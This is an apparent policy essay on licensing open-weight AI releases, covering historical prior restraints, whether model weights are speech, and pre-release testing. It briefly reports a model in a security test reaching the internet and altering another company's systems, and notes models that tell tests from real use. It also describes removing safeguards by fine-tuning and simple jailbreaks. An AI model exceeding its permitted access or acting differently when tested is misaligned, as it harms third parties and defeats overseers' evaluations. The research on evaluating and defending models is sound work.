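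If the Chinese developers did stop, the capability floor would stay at K3.1 Pro's level. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and scored below K3.1 Pro, so it did not raise the floor. On Raschka's index, the lag would grow from 93 days on 3 December to about nine months by early June 2027 if nobody released anything better. Somebody probably would, because any company with enough chips could now train K3.1 Pro further, as Moonshot did with K3 to make K3.1 Pro.

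## When states have required permission before publication

Nobody can recall released weights, so the only sure way to contain a dangerous model is to stop its release. Lawyers call a legal bar imposed before publication a prior restraint. Governments have tried to impose prior restraints on bomb designs, encryption software, a flu study and files for printing guns. Several of those attempts failed because somebody else published the same information.

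### The hydrogen-bomb article of 1979

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance journalist Howard Morland, had pieced together the design from public sources. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that the government offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, and the magazine refused. The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) Judge Robert Warren barred publication. To his knowledge, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

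The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction applies even to data that a private citizen works out alone. The government also claimed that it could suppress facts already in the public domain if combining them created an immediate and irreparable danger. This theory could apply to a language model trained entirely on published papers, since the model may combine them in a way no reader has. Officials could then suppress the combination even though every paper remained public.

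Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work, though he did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and many skilled people. He answered the argument that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that timing could be decisive, as when Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the Second World War.

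He also reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could correct the mistake if he allowed publication and it led to nuclear war. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". The same reasoning supports delaying a release of weights, because only the delay can be reversed.

The order was weak because it bound only one magazine. Scientists on the magazine's side said in an affidavit, excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, that the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the secret from public sources. In a recording kept by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor said that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had researched an article on thermonuclear weapons in a week at public libraries. The court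 order prevented the editor from saying whether that article was accurate.

In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the design from Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days. No appeals court ruled on the restraint, so Warren's opinion binds no other judge. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, probably because the factories and specialists are harder to get than the design.

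### When authors agreed to wait

Physicists withheld nuclear research from publication before any government required them to. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. Szilard tried again in 1940, when Europe was at war, and this time American physicists and journal editors agreed.

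One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper by two AI-safety researchers, cites a history of classification for what happened next. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Publication would have corrected their error. This is the best historical case for withholding research, and no court had to enforce the secrecy, because the few people who knew the result all wanted Germany to lose.

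A state could also get a text changed after printing had begun, if the publisher cooperated. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb when *Scientific American* was already printing it. The magazine reluctantly changed the text and burned 3,000 finished copies.

Cryptographers were less willing to seek permission before publishing. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineering society that presenting papers on cryptography might violate arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyers advised Martin Hellman to present his students' papers himself, because the university could more easily defend a professor. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring licences for private cryptography research would be unconstitutional.

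The NSA turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors who disagreed could still publish. George Davida, the only member to dissent, had reason to be suspicious because the government had briefly put a secrecy order on one of his inventions.

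Most papers went through this review without trouble, but it could not keep a result secret when someone cared enough to release it. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software, and his employer, Xerox, agreed not to publish it. But copies had already gone to outside readers, and one of them gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore. He posted it on an internet discussion group, and the government took no action against him.

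Foreign authors were even harder to restrain. In January 1987, American officials put a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute had invented. The researchers had already lectured on it in several countries, and the American government withdrew the order within weeks.

A voluntary review of weights would have much the same strengths and weaknesses. It would work with a developer that shared the reviewers' fears or wanted government contracts, as Xerox did. A company that releases models to take customers from its rivals would have less reason to delay publication for a review.

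### Encryption software in the courts

During the 1990s the United States controlled encryption software as a munition. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook that included source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but did not let him export a floppy disk containing the same code. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its code legally by printing it in books, shipping more than 6,000 pages to Europe and scanning them back into a computer.

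Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or the paper describing it. A trial judge ruled that Bernstein's source code was speech, like mathematical or musical notation. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, because cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts the case in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

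The panel also condemned the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application could wait at the White House indefinitely, and nobody could appeal a final refusal to a court. These faults would have been serious even if the government had been right about the danger. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the dispute ended without a final ruling. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

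Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, had a similar problem when he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export them in a printed textbook but needed a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 another federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed.

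Under the new rules, which took effect in January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code online if they emailed the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Since 2021 the government has not required the email for standard encryption. Intelligence agencies learn from such notices what is circulating but get no chance to stop it. For weights, notice would be more useful if it came weeks before release, when officials could still test the model and warn those most at risk.

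### The Dutch export licence for a flu study

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier and his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They submitted the results to the American journal *Science*. A US advisory board on biosecurity asked for the details to be left out of this paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Officials considered giving the full papers only to researchers who needed them, but found no practical way to do it. In March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka's revised paper appear, and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier's appear.

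The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence, because EU rules controlled technology related to dangerous viruses and the journal was outside the EU. He objected that scientists should not have to ask permission to publish, but applied on 24 April and got the licence three days later. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May without an American export licence, and Fouchier's followed in June.

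Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence, citing the exemptions for basic research and for information in the public domain. In 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments, holding that the study had a practical aim and that unpublished findings were not yet public. In 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside because Fouchier already had his licence, so Erasmus had nothing left to gain. The appeals court did not decide whether he had needed one.

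The Haarlem court's reasoning would help a regulator of weights. If other courts followed it, a European developer could not avoid the licence requirement by saying that it intended to give the file to everyone. But the Dutch case doesn't show that such a licence can keep anything secret, because the government approved the paper. The main dispute, between scientists and biosecurity advisers, came earlier, and by April the advisers had recommended publication.

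### Gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted the design of a plastic pistol in May 2013. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make most of the parts. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether they needed an export licence. He complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies spread to file-sharing sites.

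Wilson sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that a wrongly imposed delay would harm Wilson only temporarily, while files posted during the case would stay online permanently. This reasoning applied Warren's disparity of risk to computer files, and it would be a useful precedent for a government trying to hold back weights during a lawsuit.

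In 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to let Wilson publish. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked online publication again, so Wilson began selling the files on USB sticks by post. The federal government later kept the files under control through an exception in the commercial export rules, but they were easy to find online for most of those years.

### What separated the controls that held

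| Information | Who else had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite measurements, 1940 | A few cooperating laboratories | Stayed secret while it mattered |
| *Scientific American* article, 1950 | One magazine | Publisher cut the details |
| *The Progressive* article, 1979 | Anyone able to reconstruct it from libraries | Another newspaper published after six months |
| Merkle's encryption paper, 1989 | Xerox and outside readers | A reader leaked it |
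| Encryption software, 1990s | Programmers in many countries | Government loosened its rules |
| Fouchier's flu study, 2012 | His team, reviewers and advisers | Government granted the licence |
| Gun files, 2013 | More than 100,000 downloaders | Copies stayed online despite the orders |

The number of people who held the information, or could work it out themselves, explains most of the outcomes in the table. Morland and his editors obeyed the court, but it could not stop every amateur who could work out the design from library sources. By this measure, weights are easier to control than a bomb design, because a reporter can't reconstruct a trillion numbers in a week and the developer holds almost all the copies before release.

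The nearest equivalent to Hansen is a rival company with a comparable model. Because the lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, blocking one company's release gains about as much time as Warren's order did, unless its rivals are under the same rule. Warren's argument may apply better to weights than to bombs, because defenders can use a few months to fix software, while the same delay made little difference to countries that still had to build the factories.

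Publication abroad defeated several of these controls. Joliot-Curie's group undid Szilard's effort by publishing in 1939, and the Israeli researchers had already published abroad before any American official acted. The encryption rules were weakened most, because foreign companies could sell the products that American companies were not allowed to export. A treaty could help by putting foreign developers under the same duty.

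The State Department contacted Wilson within days and was still too late, whereas Warren issued his first order before the magazine had printed anything. A review of weights therefore needs to start before the developer uploads the file, so the developer must give notice. The review also has to end reasonably soon. Bernstein's dispute lasted most of a decade, even though little about his program was secret.

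### Whether weights are speech

American courts have not decided whether a file of weights counts as speech. Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute one. He thinks the slogan "code is speech" misreads Bernstein's case, which in his view established only that code can be speech. A court must then ask whether people use that particular code to communicate with each other, or mainly to make a machine act.

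Rozenshtein treats weights as something machines use rather than something people read, since even an expert can't read them as a programmer reads source code. Researchers learn from weights by studying them with software, but Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's answer to this kind of objection. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, yet handing someone a padlock isn't speech. If it were, everything would be speech, because every object conveys information about itself.

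He allows for exceptions. If someone published weights mainly to protest against regulation, a court would have to weigh the government's interest against the burden on the protest. Users may also have a right to run models, much as the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads its machine code. That right would seldom require open weights, since most people use models through a company's website. But the argument would be strongest against the strictest treaty, one that forbade anyone to hold a listed model, because it would also end access through websites.

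Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion but separate the weights from the algorithms that produce them. People write, discuss and teach training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects them, though perhaps less strongly when a company develops them for profit. Weights give instructions to a machine, which makes them closer to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The government would therefore have more trouble suppressing published training methods than weights, which is a problem for a control list because those methods help rivals catch up with a closed model.

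Their comparison with object code is sensible, but the precedent is weaker than they suggest. They write that the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to give object code First Amendment protection, but the court left the question open, as Rozenshtein notes, and the trial judge had thought object code was protected.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, takes the other side. After the Commerce Department's June 2026 order led Anthropic to shut down Mythos and Fable for all its users, EFF argued that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption rules, because people need these tools to express themselves. It accepted that the cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if they are rational and apply evenly.

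EFF was writing about models that a company runs for its customers, so its argument concerns the use of a model more than possession of its weights. The argument is stronger as a warning about giving officials discretion. The government had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a court suspended those sanctions. An agency that can block a release could use that power to punish a company that had annoyed it.

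An essay in Lawfare argues that language models come close to "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. If so, courts would apply their most demanding test to any rule about them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a limit on transmitting weights targets their dangerous capabilities, not any message, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

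Courts will probably find Rozenshtein's view more persuasive for an ordinary commercial release. The argument for protection is stronger when someone publishes a small model with a paper to show how it works, though few treaties would list such a model.

### What a licence to release weights would need

If a court did treat weights as speech, the government could still require a licence, but the legal test would depend on the form of the restriction. An order against one named publication, like Warren's, faces the strictest test. That test comes from the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher think a rule classifying AI research would face this test too. Officials could seldom prove such damage for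 a new model, because they would be relying on test results and guesses about what users would do.

A general licensing scheme has an easier test to meet. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

These come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction anyway, because the procedure gave film-makers too little protection against delay and error.

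In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, because the protections would be a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole system after a dangerous model is ready for release. They would also protect developers from officials with a grudge, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech.

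Each safeguard would constrain the review. Under a clear standard, officials could not refuse a model merely because it seemed powerful. They would have to show that it had reached a measurable level of ability in a named area of danger. Prompt decisions would probably be due within weeks, so officials would need testers and equipment already in place. The duty to justify a refusal would give the agency a reason to gather good evidence early, since a developer could challenge the refusal in court.

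Court review is difficult when evidence about a model's capabilities with pathogens could itself be dangerous to disclose. In *The Progressive*'s case, the judge held some hearings in secret. The magazine's lawyers had security clearances and could attend, but they could not tell their clients what they had heard. A developer in that position would struggle to contest the evidence against its model. Courts could limit the problem by showing the developer the test results while keeping the most sensitive test questions secret.

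The government might not need all four safeguards if judges saw the licence as content-neutral, like a march permit that depends on the route and not the slogans. It would then have to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. But a reviewer who reads a model's answers about viruses is plainly concerned with their content. Mark and Scher therefore warn that a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

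Mark and Scher think a licence could survive even that. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation, without requiring proof that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack. By analogy, they expect judges to accept a licence justified by the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They are less confident about the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, which a court might find too abstract. A licence that named biological weapons and cyberattacks as grounds for refusal would be safer in court than one that referred to catastrophic risk in general.

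Congress would probably have to create the licence, because courts have become unwilling to find large new powers in old statutes. Warren thought the most important difference between his case and the Pentagon Papers was that his rested on a specific law. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The existing export rules would be a poor substitute because they exempt published software. A Harvard Law Review essay links that exemption to First Amendment values.

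### How far the problem is American

Other democracies also protect speech, but most leave governments more room to act before publication. The European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid prior restraints, though the European Court of Human Rights examines them closely. The leading case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. British courts issued injunctions in 1986 that stopped newspapers from printing its contents, and the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987. In 1991 the European court accepted the injunctions up to the American publication, but found that keeping them in place afterwards violated free expression, since anyone could by then import a copy.

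That reasoning suits a licence for weights. It would let a European government hold back an unreleased model, but would weaken the case for the restriction once people could download the model elsewhere. The Haarlem court went further in the government's favour by requiring Fouchier, a scientist, to get permission for a paper that people could read and discuss. A company releasing a commercial model would have a weaker claim than he did.

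If the Chinese government required permission to publish weights, Chinese developers could not expect a court to overrule it. These developers release the strongest open-weight models, so American free-speech law is currently no obstacle to controlling most of the releases that matter. It would become an obstacle if an American company decided to release an open-weight model as capable as the best closed models, which are also American.

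A treaty would not solve the problem for the United States, because an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits, as the Supreme Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it refused to accept any duty to restrict speech that the Constitution protects. It could attach a similar reservation to a treaty on weights. Other members would then have to decide whether to hold back their own developers' models while an American court considered whether an American company could publish an equivalent model.

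## What a review before release would test

Before licensing a release of weights, officials would have to gather evidence about the model. The most detailed published examples of such testing come from AI companies that tested their own models before releasing the weights. Their work suggests that reviewers can measure fairly well what a model does after someone removes its safeguards. Predicting what other people will get the same weights to do a year later is much harder.

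### The steps of a review

Officials first need a rule about which models to review. A count of training operations is the easiest trigger to apply, but a rule that covered only newly trained base models would miss important releases. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release.

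Officials would test more capable models more thoroughly. A model that surpassed the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equaled them would get a standard set of tests, and one far behind would get a simplified check. To sort models this way, officials would first need to run a quick round of tests to get a rough idea of what each can do.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. They need to change the weights and see how the model behaves afterwards, which a chat window does not allow, so Tse and colleagues call for full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Reviewers would also want the developer's own results and an account of what it left out of the training data. Testers might do better to work on the developer's machines, because copying the weights to a government laboratory would give thieves a second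 target.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American company tested its Inkling models. Its staff measured the models' dangerous knowledge and practical skill in chemistry, biology and hacking, and tested for more ordinary misuse. Four outside organisations got early access, including FAR.AI, which examined weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran the dangerous-skill tests again. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

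At present the developer usually makes the final decision on whether to release a model. OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group review the tests of its gpt-oss models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Transformer objects that OpenAI decided without outside oversight, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Officials would at least have no financial stake in the decision, though they would still depend on the developer for much of the technical knowledge.

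Government testers have needed about three weeks per model. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published one of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights came out. A serious attempt to retrain the model for harm would add to that time. Reviewers could save some of it by starting on a nearly finished version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they would have to check that the final version was no more capable.

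### Judging a model without its safeguards

A reviewer of a closed-weight model can judge the whole product, including the filters that screen users' questions and the staff who close abusive accounts. Most of these protections are not included when people download a model's weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, for GLM-5.3, Z.AI added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the downloaded file.

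In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards trained into the model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison. But the safety organisation SaferAI had found even less resistance in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks.

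Strong refusals can keep reviewers from measuring what a model can do. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that the testers could not finish. That result is reassuring for a closed model, but if Anthropic wanted to publish the weights, reviewers would learn almost nothing from it about the model's skill and would have to remove the refusals and start again.

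Reviewers also have to decide what level of skill and resources to assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Most users could not retrain a large model themselves, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, according to Transformer. A reviewer should therefore judge a model by what a well-equipped team could modify it to do. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured level of ability than a closed one.

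Some people conclude that reviewing open-weight models is pointless because attackers will use a different version from the one that passes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave safeguards out. This reply is only partly convincing, because a company can cut off access when it catches someone fine-tuning its closed model for harm.

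MacCarthy is more persuasive about accidents. During a security test in 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which could do the same for a user who has no intention of tampering with the model. The safeguards released with the weights still matter for such users.

A review doesn't have to rely on a model's safeguards, because it can remove the refusals first and then have experts judge what the model can do. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make a virus and start a pandemic, and MacCarthy reports that the model answered. This shows that the guardrails gave little protection, but not whether the answer was any good, which experts in a review could judge. An attacker gains little by unlocking a model with little dangerous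 skill, but if the model has a lot, officials have a reason to stop the release even if the original version refuses dangerous requests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, before it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model, with about 120 billion weights, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

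In the first stage, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. In the second stage, they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

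Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of danger in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3. They also compared gpt-oss with the best open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
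|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than R1 |

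The fine-tuned model answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability available in open models without substantially advancing it.

Hacking ability hardly improved. The trained version did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, by a margin that could have been chance, and stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and the browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

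OpenAI's advisory group accepted that even robust fine-tuning had not raised gpt-oss to the High level, and the company published the weights in August 2025. The study is a useful model for official reviewers because it measured how capable an attacker could make the model, while most developers had reported only how often the original model refused requests. Thinking Machines' test of Inkling was less demanding. The company trained the model to comply but does not describe training it to be better at biology or hacking, so the result is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

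Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models, but they didn't retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This made gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it was, which is the safer error in a decision about marginal risk. But it also meant that nobody knew how dangerous the models already available could be. The researchers warned against relying on marginal risk alone.

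The researchers also lacked some things a real attacker might have. They used small training sets and basic software for running the model, and they did not try adding back the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out. An official team would struggle to do even this much without the developer's training software, which is a good argument for requiring developers to run the worst-case training themselves under official supervision.

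### Safeguards meant to survive release

A review would be easier to pass, and safer to rely on, if developers could build safeguards that were hard to remove. One approach is to train a finished model to resist later fine-tuning that would restore harmful behaviour. Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, reports that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the success rate of attacks on two leading methods from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge was still in the model.

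Another approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. The models were alike except that some never saw documents about the biology most relevant to weapons. To find those documents, the researchers first searched for listed keywords. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few keywords to need further checking. In one version of the filter, a small AI model then decided which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

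The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects and much worse on the sensitive biology. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. They also still lacked this knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid a rival safeguard. This matters for a review because many companies will fine-tune a released model without meaning to make it dangerous.

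Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of a ten-thousand-step attack at about $50. A full recovery that took ten times as long would still cost only about $500. Finding suitable text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public research collection they used, together with its companion tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous one might need rarer expertise. This obstacle could disappear quickly, because the first group to assemble such a collection could share it or the retrained model.

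Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the same idea on specialised models that analyse proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. This filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but left the rest of their performance largely intact. The effect grew with model size. Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing power for this, but it cost at most $79 for the largest. The missing data was readily available in this field, so the filter offered little protection against someone who knew what to look for.

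It is unclear how well any of this applies to the models that matter most in a review. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering works better as models grow, but warns that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Partial filtering seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as a similar closed model without that cut.

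Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that users supply. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered sensitive questions well when they were given the relevant passage, as a search tool might do. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage.

Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking than for biology. Much of the dangerous biology consists of specific facts from particular documents, whereas attackers and defenders need many of the same programming skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap among the unsolved questions. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data lowered its hacking score only modestly, which is consistent with filtering being less effective for hacking. Bengio and colleagues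 also find filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

For now, a reviewer could reasonably give a developer some credit for removing dangerous biology from the training data, as long as the review includes an attempt to teach the model the removed material. Refusal training deserves almost no credit as protection against a deliberate attacker.

### Outcomes between yes and no

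Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions, and the developer may publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation. The yellow zone between them allows limited access, such as a hosted service, access for approved researchers, or a staged release.

Z.AI, which helped to write that framework, had used a staged release for GLM-5.3 three months earlier. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI released the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the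 company said the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected, although it had deliberately trained the model to find flaws.

The delay gave some defenders two weeks to look for weaknesses using the new model. It did not make the file much safer, judging by how easily Anthropic's researchers got past the safeguards a month later. Two weeks is also short for organisations that have to test software updates before installing them. A longer delay would help them more, but would appeal less to a company whose rivals might publish first.

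Thinking Machines describes a slower path in which a company offers the model first to a small group through a hosted service, then to the public with monitoring, and perhaps later as a download. Along the way, it can offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train their own version while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Customers get much of the freedom to adapt the model, but not the privacy of running it on their own premises or any protection against the company changing its mind.

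Giving the weights to vetted users is riskier, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. Vetted access is safer when the users work on the developer's machines, or when the developer withholds only the dangerous part. Researchers have trained small models that store a chosen skill in a separate set of weights, which the developer can delete before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces one version for the public and another for trusted users. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a frontier model.

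Staged release also needs a rule for moving to the next stage. Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, but admits it has not settled what evidence should be enough or what should stop the process. Without such a rule, a company could pass through every stage on a fixed timetable and treat the lack of reported harm as proof of safety. A few weeks of monitored use would reveal common kinds of abuse, but probably not what a patient attacker would do after the monitoring ended.

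### What testing before release can miss

Any test result is a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better testers might have got more out of it. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so their behaviour during a review may not be typical. Worst-case fine-tuning probably reduces this problem, since it trains the model to do as well as it can, but doesn't remove it.

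Tools and methods that appear after the review are a bigger problem. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. By August it had trained the same base model further to produce GLM-5.3, raising the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4. A reviewer who tested GLM-5.2 as released in June would have measured less than half the score that further training achieved within two months. Z.AI knew the model better than an outsider would, but other companies and governments also have good training teams.

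The gpt-oss study could easily have missed a change like this. The version trained for hacking improved very little, and the researchers attributed most of its failures to poor time management and tool use. The whole industry was working to fix these general faults through training and better software around the model. If a model knows the subject but handles long tasks badly, a reviewer should be wary of assuming that the weakness will last.

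Cheaper computing can have a similar effect without any new method. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not someone searching a copy of a program in private. As computing prices fall, more people can afford to search this way.

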